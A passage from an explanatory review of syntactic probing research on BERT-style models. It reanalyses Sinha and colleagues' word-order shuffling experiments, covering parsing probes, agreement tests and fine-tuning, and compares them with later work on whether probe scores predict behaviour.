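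Suppose one probe memorises 10% of the permuted heads and finds 60% of the real ones, while a larger one memorises 40% and finds 80%. The best available accuracy is 0 up to a complexity of 0.1, then 0.6 up to 0.4, then 0.8 up to 1. The hypervolume is

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.66.

Another probe that memorises 50% and finds 70% would add nothing, because the 80% probe is simpler and more accurate.

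Pimentel and colleagues also found that popular probing tasks were too easy. They built two dictionaries that use no language model. The first gives each word its most frequent part of speech in the training data, and in English it was right 86% of the time. A similar dictionary was right 68% of the time on arc labelling, where the probe sees two linked words and must name the relation between them (such as subject or object).

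Their harder task is to find the head of every word. They started from a well-known parser and removed its LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word. What remains has two small neural networks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), one for words as possible heads and one for words as dependents:

uᵢ = MLP_head(hᵢ),  vⱼ = MLP_dep(hⱼ),  lᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀ W vⱼ,

p(i is the head of j) = exp(lᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(lₖⱼ).

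Here hᵢ is the language model's vector for word i, and W is a matrix that the probe learns. For *small* in *The old dog chased a small cat*, the probe scores every word as a possible head and should give *cat* the highest probability. The score for *cat* depends only on the vectors for *cat* and *small*, so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must be in those two vectors.

On the English Web Treebank, one-hot vectors had a hypervolume of 0.32, random vectors 0.39 and fastText, another set of fixed word vectors, 0.40. RoBERTa reached 0.54 and BERT 0.57. Pimentel and colleagues take the gap as evidence that models like BERT encode much more usable syntax than fixed word vectors do.

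Part of the gap may come simply from position embeddings. Fixed word vectors carry no positions, so the probe can't determine which of two nouns an article precedes. BERT's input includes position embeddings, which give the probe this information even if BERT has learned no syntax. Sinha and colleagues removed this advantage by comparing models that all have position embeddings but were trained on different text.

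### Parsing scores after shuffled pretraining

Sinha and colleagues ran the parsing probe on the English Web Treebank, with 12,543 training sentences, and on the Penn Treebank, with 39,832. They tested a linear version and one with MLPs. For each, they tried 50 random settings, varying the number of layers from 0 to 5, the layer size from 32 to 1,024 and the dropout (the share of units switched off at random during training) from 0 to 0.5. They chose the setting with the best score on a development set, then reported its score on separate test sentences.

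The table gives the UAS, averaged over three models pretrained from different random seeds, with the standard deviation.

| Pretraining text | Web, MLP | Penn, MLP | Web, linear | Penn, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-order | 80.41 ± 0.85 | 86.99 ± 1.49 | 66.26 ± 1.59 | 66.47 ± 2.77 |
| 4-gram-shuffled | 78.04 ± 2.06 | 85.62 ± 1.09 | 65.61 ± 1.99 | 66.49 ± 2.02 |
| 3-gram-shuffled | 77.80 ± 3.09 | 85.89 ± 1.01 | 64.89 ± 2.63 | 66.11 ± 1.68 |
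| 2-gram-shuffled | 78.22 ± 0.88 | 84.72 ± 0.55 | 64.96 ± 2.32 | 64.69 ± 2.50 |
| Word-shuffled | 69.26 ± 6.00 | 79.43 ± 0.96 | 56.24 ± 5.05 | 57.20 ± 2.76 |
| Unigram-resampled | 74.15 ± 0.93 | 80.07 ± 0.79 | 65.69 ± 7.35 | 57.28 ± 1.42 |

On the Penn Treebank with the MLP probe, the word-shuffled model reaches 91% of the natural-order model's score. This is slightly below the 92% reached by the unigram-resampled model, which was trained on random words.

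A better measure is how much of the natural-order model's lead over the unigram-resampled model remains after shuffling. On the Web Treebank with the MLP probe, that lead is 80.41 − 74.15 = 6.26 points. The 2-gram-shuffled model leads the unigram-resampled model by 4.07 points, so it keeps 65% of the lead. A negative figure in the next table means that a model did worse than the unigram-resampled model. The table leaves out the linear probe on the Web Treebank, where the natural-order model leads by only 0.57 points and the unigram-resampled score varies by more than seven points.

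| Share of the lead kept | Web, MLP | Penn, MLP | Penn, linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-gram-shuffled | 62% | 80% | 100% |
| 3-gram-shuffled | 58% | 84% | 96% |
| 2-gram-shuffled | 65% | 67% | 81% |
| Word-shuffled | −78% | −9% | −1% |

So the claim that probes still succeed after shuffling is well supported for n-gram shuffling, where the models keep more than half of the lead in every column, but poorly supported for full word shuffling, where the model keeps none of it.

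The n-gram result shows that a model can do nearly as well on this probe with local word order alone, not that word order is unnecessary. Even the 2-gram-shuffled text keeps more than half of the original pairs of neighbouring words, and many English dependencies link neighbours. In the training text, articles and adjectives still come directly before their nouns millions of times.

The word-shuffled result also counts against the co-occurrence explanation. If the probe relied on information about which words share a sentence, it should score clearly higher on the word-shuffled model, which learned this information, than on the unigram-resampled model, which did not. The two models score about the same on the Penn Treebank, and the word-shuffled model scores about five points lower on the Web Treebank.

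That last gap may be chance, because the word-shuffled model's scores on the Web Treebank have a standard deviation of six points over three runs. Sinha and colleagues point out the overlap. They summarise the results as a steady rise from the word-shuffled and unigram-resampled models through 2-gram, 3-gram and 4-gram shuffling to natural order. The two ends of that ranking are clear, but the order of the three n-gram models is not, since the 2-gram-shuffled model scores highest of the three with the MLP probe on the Web Treebank.

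### Parts of speech, arc labels and hypervolumes

The gaps are smaller on the easier tasks. The next table lists the MLP probe's accuracy for parts of speech and arc labels, and then the hypervolume for parsing.

| Pretraining text | Part of speech, Web | Part of speech, Penn | Arc label, Web | Arc label, Penn | Hypervolume, Web | Hypervolume, Penn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-order | 93.74 | 97.07 | 89.63 | 93.96 | 0.528 | 0.682 |
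| 4-gram-shuffled | 92.83 | 96.96 | 88.66 | 93.49 | 0.525 | 0.683 |
| 3-gram-shuffled | 92.89 | 97.03 | 88.69 | 93.46 | 0.528 | 0.689 |
| 2-gram-shuffled | 93.39 | 96.96 | 88.57 | 93.27 | 0.529 | 0.681 |
| Word-shuffled | 88.60 | 95.33 | 83.55 | 91.10 | 0.489 | 0.648 |
| Unigram-resampled | 89.10 | 94.12 | 84.93 | 89.98 | 0.510 | 0.640 |

The standard deviations of the accuracies are about one point or less, except for the word-shuffled model on the Web Treebank, where they exceed three points. The same three pretrained models gave stable results on the Penn Treebank, so it is the safer basis for comparison.

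On parts of speech and arc labels, the word-shuffled model beats the one trained on random words, keeping 41% and 28% of the natural-order model's lead, respectively. Knowing which words occur together apparently helps a little with classifying words and relations, though it doesn't help with finding heads.

Sinha and colleagues report that the word-shuffled model's average deficit on the Penn Treebank is 3.5 points for both part-of-speech and arc-label probing. However, averaging their linear and MLP results gives 3.5 points for parts of speech and 4.4 for arc labels. With the linear probe alone, the deficits are 5.3 and 6.0 points, so it separates the models better than the MLP probe does.

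They also report minimal differences in hypervolume between the natural-order model and the shuffled ones. This holds for the three n-gram-shuffled models, which are all within 0.007 of the natural-order model on both treebanks. But hypervolume hardly separates any of the models. The natural-order model leads the unigram-resampled one by only 0.018 on the Web Treebank and by 0.042 on the Penn Treebank, where the unigram-resampled model has a standard deviation of 0.05. Since even a model trained on random words comes this close, hypervolume can't show much about what the shuffled models have lost.

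### Why a model trained on random words scores 74

Although the unigram-resampled model learned from random words, the probe finds the correct head for 74% of the words in the Web Treebank.

Part of the answer is that the probe can guess many heads from word identity. The random vectors of Pimentel and colleagues encode only word identity, since each word in the vocabulary has its own random list of numbers. These vectors reached a hypervolume of 0.39.

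The unigram-resampled model reached 0.510. If both papers measured complexity in the same way, that score is 87% of the way from the score for random vectors to the score for the natural-order model. The same measure seems likely, since the papers report similar figures for RoBERTa. This rough comparison suggests that something other than word identity or knowledge of English raises the score.

Word position is the most obvious explanation for the probe's success. Sinha and colleagues probed the models with ordinary sentences, so the probe could combine each word's position with English word-order rules learned from the annotated sentences. The language model's representations only had to preserve the positions.

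The training text kept the pieces of each word together, so attention to neighbouring tokens was still useful. The model may therefore also have learned to mix in information from those neighbours. The vector for *small* would then contain traces of *a* and *cat*, which the probe could use.

This could also explain why the word-shuffled model does no better, though that is only a guess. To predict a hidden word from scrambled text, the model has to collect information from the entire sentence. Its vectors may therefore blend many words, while a model trained on random words gains little from blending them and leaves word identity and position easy to read.

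Probing an untrained model would show how much the training on random words contributes to the score. Sinha and colleagues include an untrained model in their experiments on language tasks but leave it out of their tables of probe results. If it also scored about 74, the architecture and the probe's training would account for the whole score. If it scored 60, the other 14 points would come from what the model learned from random words, such as attention to neighbours.

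*Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (2023) also uses a baseline of this kind, a fully random copy of multilingual BERT, to estimate how much information about dependencies comes from the architecture and the probe's training. It tests a second copy that keeps the trained word embeddings but has random layers above them, and reports that the random layers did not make dependency labels harder to predict.

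*Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) randomises only the attention layers and keeps the word and position embeddings. It predicts that this will be a strong baseline because random layers in ELMo, an earlier language model, had been surprisingly competitive for parsing.

A random network yields very little syntax without a trained probe. *Perturbed Masking* (2020) extracts dependency trees from BERT without training on annotated trees. With this method, a randomly initialised BERT scored a UAS of 16.9 on a set of short newspaper sentences and 10.2 on another treebank, while the best scores for the pretrained BERT were 58.6 and 41.7. These numbers are not comparable with those of Sinha and colleagues, but they suggest that an untrained model's score in a probing experiment would come mostly from the probe's training.

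### A parser that hides the differences

Sinha and colleagues also tried a much stronger probe, a state-of-the-art parser that Yu Zhang, Zhenghua Li and Min Zhang published in 2020. It gave almost the same UAS for every model.

| Pretraining text | Web Treebank | Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|
| Natural-order | 90.92 | 95.42 |
| 4-gram-shuffled | 90.88 | 95.77 |
| 3-gram-shuffled | 91.05 | 95.73 |
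| 2-gram-shuffled | 91.11 | 95.74 |
| Word-shuffled | 91.18 | 95.90 |
| Unigram-resampled | 90.47 | 95.81 |

On the Web Treebank, the word-shuffled model scores slightly higher than the natural-order model. On the Penn Treebank, the natural-order model scores lowest, below even the model trained on random words. The models' scores span 0.71 points on one treebank and 0.48 on the other.

Sinha and colleagues suspect two causes. The parser has several LSTMs and separate MLPs for heads and dependents, so it can learn most of the task by itself. It also reduces the language model's vectors to 100 dimensions before combining them with its own learned vectors, which limits the language model's influence. The parser's published results support this, since adding BERT made little difference.

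This is the extreme case that Pimentel and colleagues warned about. An LSTM reads the words in order, so the parser can learn English syntax from its annotated sentences and needs almost nothing from the language model. The scores of about 91 and 95 are good parsing results, but we can infer very little from them about the six models.

### Probes on whole sentences

The ten SentEval probes, which Conneau and colleagues designed in 2018, test a single vector for the whole sentence rather than a vector for each word. Sinha and colleagues ran them on the final layer of each model, using classifiers with up to 200 hidden units, and averaged the accuracy over three pretraining seeds.

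| Probe | What it has to predict | Natural-order | 2-gram-shuffled | Word-shuffled | Unigram-resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Sentence length | 78.92 | 93.54 | 88.33 | 86.69 |
| WordContent | Which word from a fixed list occurs | 31.83 | 62.52 | 64.03 | 36.60 |
| TreeDepth | Depth of the syntax tree | 35.97 | 41.40 | 40.24 | 32.53 |
| TopConstituents | The main phrases, in order | 78.26 | 74.31 | 70.94 | 61.54 |
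| BigramShift | Whether two neighbouring words have traded places | 81.82 | 75.44 | 58.37 | 57.42 |
| Tense | Tense of the main verb | 87.83 | 87.91 | 87.88 | 68.45 |
| SubjNumber | Singular or plural subject | 85.05 | 84.88 | 83.49 | 71.25 |
| ObjNumber | Singular or plural object | 75.94 | 83.98 | 83.44 | 66.63 |
| OddManOut | Whether another word has replaced a noun or verb | 58.40 | 57.60 | 56.51 | 50.06 |
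| CoordInversion | Whether two joined clauses have traded places | 70.87 | 59.46 | 56.98 | 56.26 |

BigramShift depends most directly on word order. The word-shuffled model barely beats the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, because *old dog* and *dog old* were equally likely in its training text. It keeps only 4% of the natural-order model's lead over random words, while the 2-gram-shuffled model keeps 74%. Both shuffled models show a similar collapse on CoordInversion.

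On TopConstituents, the word-shuffled model keeps 56% of the lead. Information about which words tend to occur in the same sentence seems to help predict a sentence's main phrases. For example, a sentence containing *who* or *why* is more likely to be a question.

The natural-order model comes first on two syntactic probes, TopConstituents and BigramShift. On TopConstituents it leads the unigram-resampled model by 16.7 points and the word-shuffled model by 7.3. On BigramShift the leads are practically the same, at 24.4 and 23.5 points, although Sinha and colleagues stress that the lead over the unigram-resampled model is much larger on both probes.

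On TreeDepth, by contrast, the word-shuffled model beats the natural-order model, but this may reflect sentence length and have little to do with syntax. Longer sentences usually have deeper trees, so a probe can predict depth fairly well from length. The natural-order model also has the lowest score on Length, nine points behind the word-shuffled model.

Using the final layer may also have put the natural-order model at a disadvantage. Sinha and colleagues wanted to re-examine the conclusions of Jawahar and colleagues (2019), who had found syntactic information mainly in BERT's middle layers. Comparing each model's best layer would have been fairer.

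Tense can often be read from a verb's ending, and the number of a subject or object from the noun's ending, without using word order. The word-shuffled model matches or comes close to the natural-order model on tense and subject number, and is well ahead on object number. The unigram-resampled model scores 12 to 19 points lower than the word-shuffled model on these probes, so co-occurrence makes a large difference here, unlike in the parsing results.

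### Nearby and distant dependencies

An average over all dependencies can hide where a model fails. Abdou and colleagues suspected that shuffled models do well on links between neighbours and struggle as the words get further apart. They define the length of a dependency as |i − j|, where i and j are the positions of the two words. The six links in the example have these lengths:

- 1: *old–dog*, *dog–chased*, *small–cat*
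- 2: *The–dog*, *a–cat*
- 3: *chased–cat*

A model could find all the links of length 1 and miss the rest, and still get half of this sentence right.

They replaced the Pareto probe because its additional MLPs for heads and dependents make it act "more like a parser". Their bilinear probe, which Hewitt and Liang had used in 2019, learns a single transformation W directly on the model's vectors and computes a score of the form hᵢᵀ W hⱼ. They trained it on the English Web Treebank for every layer and for a weighted mix of all layers, and compared each model's UAS with that of the natural-order model at lengths 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 or more.

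The gap between the natural-order model and the no-position model, which is missing from Sinha and colleagues' probe tables, grew almost linearly with link length. The gap for the word-shuffled model varied less regularly but was consistently smallest on links of length 1. Abdou and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to attend to adjacent tokens.

This fits the parsing scores. Links between neighbouring words are the easiest to find from positions alone, and they are common in English, so a shuffled model can get many heads right without representing the structure of the whole sentence. But the pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because if every model finds most of the short links, there is less room for a gap at length 1 than at length 5, even if shuffling harms both equally.

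The bilinear probe answers the objection that the MLPs do the parsing, and the linear version of the Pareto probe nearly does too. With the linear version, the word-shuffled model trails the natural-order model by 10.0 points on the Web Treebank and 9.3 on the Penn Treebank. With the MLP probe, the gaps are 11.2 and 7.6 points, so the MLPs did not create the gap or consistently shrink it.

All of these parsing probes score pairs of words as head and dependent, whereas Hewitt and Manning's structural probe measures distances in a tree. The structural probe is still in use. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) trains it on the English Web Treebank for large language models, again with a projection to 64 dimensions, and compares the predicted distance between two words across different kinds of sentence. The average distance in its baseline sentences is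 about 2 to 3, and the differences it reports are roughly 0.1 to 0.5, or 5% to 20% of that. Because these differences are small, it matters how much of a predicted distance the probe could derive from the words and their positions alone.

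## Behavioural tests and language tasks on the same models

A supervised probe learns from annotated sentences, so its score reflects both what the language model encodes and what the probe learned in training. Behavioural tests avoid this problem because they don't train a probe. Sinha and colleagues gave their models sentences with one word hidden and compared the probabilities each model assigned to a grammatical and an ungrammatical candidate word.

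### An agreement item step by step

Most of these tests use subject-verb agreement. In *The dogs near the cat are hungry*, the verb is plural because its subject is *dogs*. The test works like this:

1. Hide the verb: *The dogs near the cat ___ hungry*.
2. Read off the probabilities that the model gives to *are* and *is* in the gap.
3. Count the item as correct if *are* has the higher probability.

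If the model gives 0.30 to *are* and 0.12 to *is*, it passes. Guessing would be right half the time.

*The dogs near the cat ___ hungry* is difficult because a model that matches the verb to the nearest noun would predict *is* instead of *are*. Co-occurrence doesn't help either, because *The cat near the dogs ___ hungry* has the same six words around the gap but needs *is*. A model that used only information about which words share a sentence would make the same prediction for both and get exactly one right.

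### Three sets of test sentences

Sinha and colleagues used three existing sets of sentences. Linzen and colleagues (2016) collected Wikipedia sentences with a present-tense verb and at least one noun between the verb and its subject. They fall into four groups by the number of such nouns, from one to four. Gulordava and colleagues (2018) replaced words with random others of the same part of speech and inflection, so that meaning gives little help. Marvin and Linzen (2018) constructed pairs of sentences that differ in one word. The pairs cover agreement in several kinds of sentence and also reflexives, such as *itself* and *themselves*.

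Researchers still use the older sets. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) used the Linzen sentences and the natural part of the Gulordava set to check whether the choice of test sentences affects which units in recent models respond to grammar.

### Scores after shuffled pretraining

The table gives the percentage of items on which each model preferred the correct word. The figure after ± mostly reflects how much a model's accuracy varies across the kinds of sentence in a set.

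| Pretraining text | Linzen | Gulordava | Marvin and Linzen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-order | 91.17 ± 2.6 | 68.66 ± 11.6 | 88.05 ± 6.5 |
| 4-gram-shuffled | 66.93 ± 3.2 | 69.47 ± 4.9 | 70.66 ± 12.5 |
| 3-gram-shuffled | 64.60 ± 2.7 | 66.10 ± 5.9 | 73.82 ± 15.7 |
| 2-gram-shuffled | 61.27 ± 3.1 | 60.20 ± 7.6 | 73.95 ± 14.3 |
| Word-shuffled | 58.96 ± 1.8 | 68.10 ± 14.4 | 70.69 ± 11.6 |
| Unigram-resampled | 65.36 ± 7.1 | 60.88 ± 24.3 | 50.10 ± 0.2 |

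On the Linzen set, the natural-order model scores 41 points above chance, the 4-gram-shuffled model 17, and the word-shuffled model 9. The 4-gram-shuffled model keeps about 41% of the natural-order model's lead over chance. With the MLP probe on the Penn Treebank, it keeps 80% of the natural-order model's lead over the unigram-resampled model.

The word-shuffled model's accuracy ranges from 53% to 88% across the 13 kinds of sentence in the Marvin and Linzen set. The next table shows four of them, with invented examples. The numbers in brackets are the average difference between the probabilities of the correct and the incorrect word, in percentage points.

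| Kind of sentence | Example | Natural-order | 4-gram-shuffled | Word-shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | *The dogs are/is* | 95.3 (31.35) | 88.8 (30.57) | 86.0 (0.57) |
| Simple reflexive | *The dog hurt itself/themselves* | 91.0 (2.72) | 91.0 (3.07) | 88.0 (0.10) |
| Across a prepositional phrase | *The dogs near the cat are/is* | 89.9 (27.06) | 60.6 (0.91) | 70.3 (0.68) |
| Across an object relative clause | *The dogs that the cat chased are/is* | 90.0 (29.16) | 61.3 (1.16) | 60.2 (1.70) |

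The shuffled models do well when the sentence has only one noun, because a plural noun suggests a plural verb wherever it appears. Their accuracy falls when there is a second noun and the model has to identify which one is the subject.

The 4-gram-shuffled model's simple-agreement score is the clearest sign of what a model can learn from local word order. Its probability difference is 30.57 points, almost the same as the natural-order model's. Shuffling 4-grams leaves many subjects next to their verbs and changes short sentences very little. When a relative clause separates the subject from the verb, the shuffled model's probability difference drops to about one point.

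### Singular bias and tiny probabilities

The unigram-resampled model's 65% on the Linzen set is surprising, because a model trained on randomly sampled words can't learn agreement. Sinha and colleagues found that the score was partly due to the test set, which had many more singular verbs than plural ones. A model that always gave the singular form a higher probability would score well without using the subject.

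The original, unbalanced data fit this explanation closely. The next table compares the share of singular items with the unigram-resampled model's accuracy.

| Nouns between subject and verb | Singular items | Plural items | Share singular | Unigram-resampled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14,011 | 10,112 | 58% | 62.6% |
| 2 | 3,120 | 1,312 | 70% | 71.2% |
| 3 | 733 | 215 | 77% | 74.1% |
| 4 | 206 | 51 | 80% | 80.0% |

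To correct the bias, Sinha and colleagues repeated items until each group had equal numbers of singular and plural verbs. In the group with four intervening nouns, for example, they brought both counts up to 300. The results for the Linzen and Gulordava sets in the first table use the balanced data.

Balancing did not remove the whole problem. The unigram-resampled model still scored 76.3% with four intervening nouns, although always preferring the singular would now give only 50%. That group has only 51 different plural sentences, and repeating them adds no new evidence.

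Sinha and colleagues attribute the remaining oddities to extremely low probabilities. The accuracy score counts an item as correct whenever the right word has the higher probability, even if the two probabilities are 0.00002 and 0.00001. On Linzen sentences with one intervening noun, the average difference between the two probabilities was 25.04 points for the natural-order model, 4.01 for the 4-gram-shuffled model and 0.08 for the word-shuffled model. It rounded to zero for the unigram-resampled model, whose preferences on these sentences are therefore close to meaningless.

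On Marvin and Linzen's sentences that have an object relative clause without *that*, the word-shuffled model is slightly more accurate than the natural-order model (78.9% against 77.4%). But the difference in probability between the right and wrong forms is 0.15 points for the word-shuffled model and 13.84 points for the natural-order model, so only the natural-order model clearly predicts the right form.

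The difference in probabilities also depends on how strongly the model expects the verb in either form. If a model finds ten other verbs more likely than *are* or *is*, the difference will be tiny even if the model gives *are* five times the probability of *is*. The ratio of the two probabilities would separate knowledge of agreement from the ability to guess the verb, but Sinha and colleagues report only the difference.

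### The exception on the Gulordava set

The natural-order model scores 68.66% on the Gulordava set. The word-shuffled model scores half a point lower, and the 4-gram-shuffled model scores slightly higher than both. This looks like a serious exception, since these sentences were designed to test grammar without help from meaning.

Most of it comes from one small group of sentences. The overall score is roughly the unweighted average of the scores for three groups, numbered 0, 1 and 2, apparently by the number of intervening nouns.

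| Group | Natural-order | 4-gram-shuffled | Word-shuffled | Unigram-resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.4 | 63.8 | 53.7 | 47.8 |
| 1 | 72.8 | 71.5 | 70.8 | 44.5 |
| 2 | 55.6 | 74.1 | 81.5 | 88.9 |

In group 2, the model trained on random words scores highest and the natural-order model scores far below the others. Every score in this group is consistent with a test of nine sentences (55.6% is five out of nine, and 88.9% is eight), so a few sentences count as much toward the average as each of the larger groups. Without group 2, the natural-order model averages 76.1% and the word-shuffled model 62.3%.

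The near-tie in group 1 remains. Random words leave few clues about which verb belongs in the gap, so the probabilities are also low here for every model, with a difference of only about 2.5 points for the natural-order model. The Gulordava results are too noisy to contradict the other two sets or add much support.

### Why behavioural tests separate the models

A supervised probe can learn from its annotated sentences that subjects usually come before verbs. In a behavioural test, the model has to have learned this in pretraining.

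Attachment scores also include many easy links between neighbouring words, whereas every sentence in the Linzen set has a noun that could mislead the model. A model that handles nearby words well but fails to identify the subject can therefore have a high attachment score and still do badly on agreement.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that behavioural tests identify some syntactic failures that supervised probes miss. They also use the results to argue against the suggestion that a model might "unshuffle" its training text by using word co-occurrence to infer the normal order. If the models had done this, they should have performed better on agreement.

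The test uses ordinary sentences, which neither the word-shuffled model nor the n-gram-shuffled models saw in training. Sinha and colleagues scrambled test text in each of the ways they had used for training and measured how well each model predicted it. The 2-gram-, 3-gram- and 4-gram-shuffled models each did best on text scrambled in the same way as their training text. Some of the shuffled models' trouble with ordered sentences may therefore come from unfamiliar input.

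Unfamiliar word order is probably a smaller problem for the word-shuffled model, which did not do best on its own kind of text. It was trained on words in almost any order, so an ordered sentence should not be especially unusual input. Still, a low score shows only that the model's final predictions don't favour the right form. Its internal vectors could encode whether the subject is singular or plural without affecting the prediction.

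### Do probe scores predict behaviour in other models?

Probes and behaviour might agree better in ordinary models than in shuffled ones, which are artificial. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 models with published weights and up to eight billion parameters, including GPT-2, RoBERTa and Llama 3.1.

For each model they trained three syntactic probes on the Penn Treebank: Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, a variant of it, and a probe that predicts each word's head. They then measured behaviour on BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. An example is *Many girls insulted themselves*, which should have a higher probability than *Many girls insulted herself*. They applied the probes to the grammatical sentences and fitted a straight line across the models:

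BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score + error.

They also needed a control, because a generally better model might do well on both measures for reasons unrelated to syntax. The control probe predicts how far apart two words are in GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors, and uses only pairs of words with the same part of speech. If it predicted BLiMP scores as well as the syntactic probes did, the syntactic probes' success would be weak evidence about syntax.

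For the structural probe, the slope β₁ was 0.133, so a UUAS ten points higher predicted a BLiMP score about 1.3 points higher. The relation explained about 5% of the variation between models and was not statistically significant (p = 0.117). For the probe that predicts heads, the slope was zero. On subject-verb agreement alone, the structural probe's slope was slightly negative and also not significant.

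Of 13 groups of grammatical phenomena, only agreement between a pronoun and its antecedent showed a significant relation, and only with two of the three probes. Agarwal and colleagues caution against giving this result much weight, because their non-syntactic control probe also predicted one phenomenon, irregular word forms.

They then looked at individual sentences from two difficult sets on subject-verb agreement and two on questions and relative clauses. For each set, they identified the link in the tree that should matter most, such as the one between subject and verb, and checked whether the probe found it in the same sentences where the model preferred the grammatical version. In three of the four sets, the two results matched only 40% to 60% of the time for most models.

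That is about what one would expect if the two results were unrelated. If the probe finds the link in 60% of sentences and the model passes 80% of the pairs, independent results would match in 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of cases.

Another test compared each model's UUAS on the sentences it passed with its UUAS on those it failed. Only 8 of the 67 sets had five or more models with a significantly higher UUAS on the sentences they passed.

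The evidence is stronger for individual sentences than for whole models. With 32 models, a modest relation is hard to detect, and Agarwal and colleagues note that the models' BLiMP scores vary little. Those models all learned from ordinary text. The models of Sinha and colleagues differ much more in what they could learn about word order, so they are a better test of whether probes can detect that difference. Still, the practical lesson from both studies is that one can't infer from a high attachment score that a model will choose the right verb.

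### Later work on probes and behaviour

In 2026, Graichen and colleagues found that 85% of 147 probing-based studies reported recovering syntactic information, and this rate differed little between grammatical phenomena. Behavioural results varied much more. On BLiMP, the median score was above 85% for every kind of agreement but below 75% for several phenomena that also involve meaning, such as which noun a pronoun can refer to. Graichen and colleagues see this mismatch as further evidence that successful probing does not reliably measure how well a model represents or uses syntax, though they add that journals and conferences may favour positive results.

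Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, compared probes and behaviour on the same sentences. In *John told Mary to leave*, Mary is the one who should leave, but in *John promised Mary to leave*, it is John, even though *Mary* is closer to *leave*. For 48 items in English, Chinese and German, the researchers measured which name seven models preferred and how well a linear probe could identify the correct one.

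On sentences like the one about promising, the small chat model Qwen3-0.6B Instruct answered only 25% of questions correctly, worse than guessing, while a probe on its vectors was right 90% of the time. A larger 14-billion-parameter version chose the right paraphrase in 58% of cases, compared with 100% accuracy for the probe. Lu and colleagues conclude that the models encode the relation but tend to choose the nearest noun when they answer.

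The probe scores may be too high. There are only 24 sentences of the difficult kind, and each score is the best result from many layers and several combinations of vectors. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the best result makes the score optimistic.

Lu and colleagues argue that ordinary models fail to use information they have. For the word-shuffled model, a more plausible explanation is that the probe learned the rule from its own training data.

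Behavioural tests have critics too. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, point out that a sentence's probability also depends on its length, on how common its words are and on how plausible its meaning is. They looked for grammaticality in the vectors instead, with a probe that does almost no learning. It averages the vectors of grammatical sentences, μ₁, and of ungrammatical ones, μ₀, and takes the difference:

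θ = μ₁ − μ₀.

The probe centres the vectors, then classifies a sentence with vector x as grammatical if θᵀx is above zero. Across 25 models, Li and Kim found a clear separation between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, which carried over to other grammatical phenomena and, to some degree, to other languages. They compared each probe with one fitted to randomly shuffled labels to guard against chance success.

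All 25 models were trained on ordinary text and scored above chance on BLiMP. A model trained on word-shuffled text would be a useful addition. If the simple probe also separated the sentences in that model, it would be detecting something other than knowledge of English word order.

### Language tasks after fine-tuning

Most users of BERT and RoBERTa wanted them for practical tasks, such as recognising whether two questions mean the same thing. They fine-tuned the model, continuing its training on labelled examples of the task. Like supervised probing, fine-tuning uses ordinary sentences, but it also changes the language model itself, which gives the model even more opportunity to learn what it missed.

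Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned their models on tasks from GLUE, a popular collection of language tasks, and on PAWS. The table gives the accuracies.

| Task | What the model has to decide | Natural-order | Word-shuffled | Unigram-resampled | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | Whether two questions mean the same | 91.25 | 91.01 | 85.57 | 81.53 |
| SST-2 | Whether a film review is positive | 93.75 | 90.41 | 83.17 | 82.00 |
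| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 92.45 | 89.05 | 66.94 | 62.17 |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither | 86.08 | 82.64 | 71.93 | 65.70 |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences from the news mean the same | 89.09 | 86.06 | 70.57 | 70.32 |
| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | 73.62 | 68.48 | 53.70 | 52.97 |
| PAWS | Whether two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same | 94.49 | 89.69 | 58.59 | 56.62 |

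On average, the word-shuffled model scores only 3.3 points below the natural-order model, and the 4-gram-shuffled model scores 1.3 points below it. The unigram-resampled model scores about 18 points below. Co-occurrence therefore accounts for most of the benefit of pretraining on these tasks, although it did not improve parsing in the supervised probes.

Some of the tasks hardly need pretraining. A model without pretraining reaches 82% on film reviews after fine-tuning, since words like *awful* reveal the answer. PAWS is more informative because its designers built it to require word order, but even there the word-shuffled model keeps 87% of the natural-order model's lead over the model without pretraining.

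To find out where the word-shuffled model gets the word-order information it needs for PAWS, Sinha and colleagues also shuffled the fine-tuning examples and tested the models on unshuffled sentences. The word-shuffled model dropped from 89.69% to 73.34%, so it must have learned to use word order from the unshuffled fine-tuning examples. The natural-order model dropped from 94.49% to 72.03%, though its results varied widely between runs. Both models lost only one to three points on QNLI, and the drop on QQP was slight, so those two tasks don't seem to need much word-order information.

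A model may also be able to do well on PAWS without understanding who did what to whom. Sinha and colleagues cite Yu and Ettinger (2021) on a possible shortcut in the dataset, based on the distance between the swapped words, which a model could learn during fine-tuning.

### The advantage of natural order when examples are few

If models pretrained on shuffled text learn word order during fine-tuning, natural-order pretraining should help most when the model has seen few fine-tuning examples. Sinha and colleagues tested this with minimum description length, which measures how many bits are needed to transmit a task's answers.

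Suppose a sender transmits the correct labels to a receiver who already has the sentences and the same model. If the model gives the correct label probability p, an efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for it. That is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.15 bits when p is 0.9. A model that learns a task from few examples soon predicts well, so its labels take fewer bits in total.

They divided each task's examples into nine blocks of increasing size, from 64 examples up to 10,000. They trained the models on eight blocks and measured how many bits each model needed to encode the ninth. The natural-order model consistently needed the fewest. Its lead over the shuffled models was large on RTE, PAWS and CoLA, which tests whether a sentence is grammatical. On PAWS, the lead shrank as fine-tuning continued.

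Sinha and colleagues conclude that large fine-tuning datasets have mostly cancelled out the effect of word order in pretraining. Two models that differ after pretraining can therefore reach similar accuracy after fine-tuning, much as different models scored similarly with the strong parser in the probing experiments.

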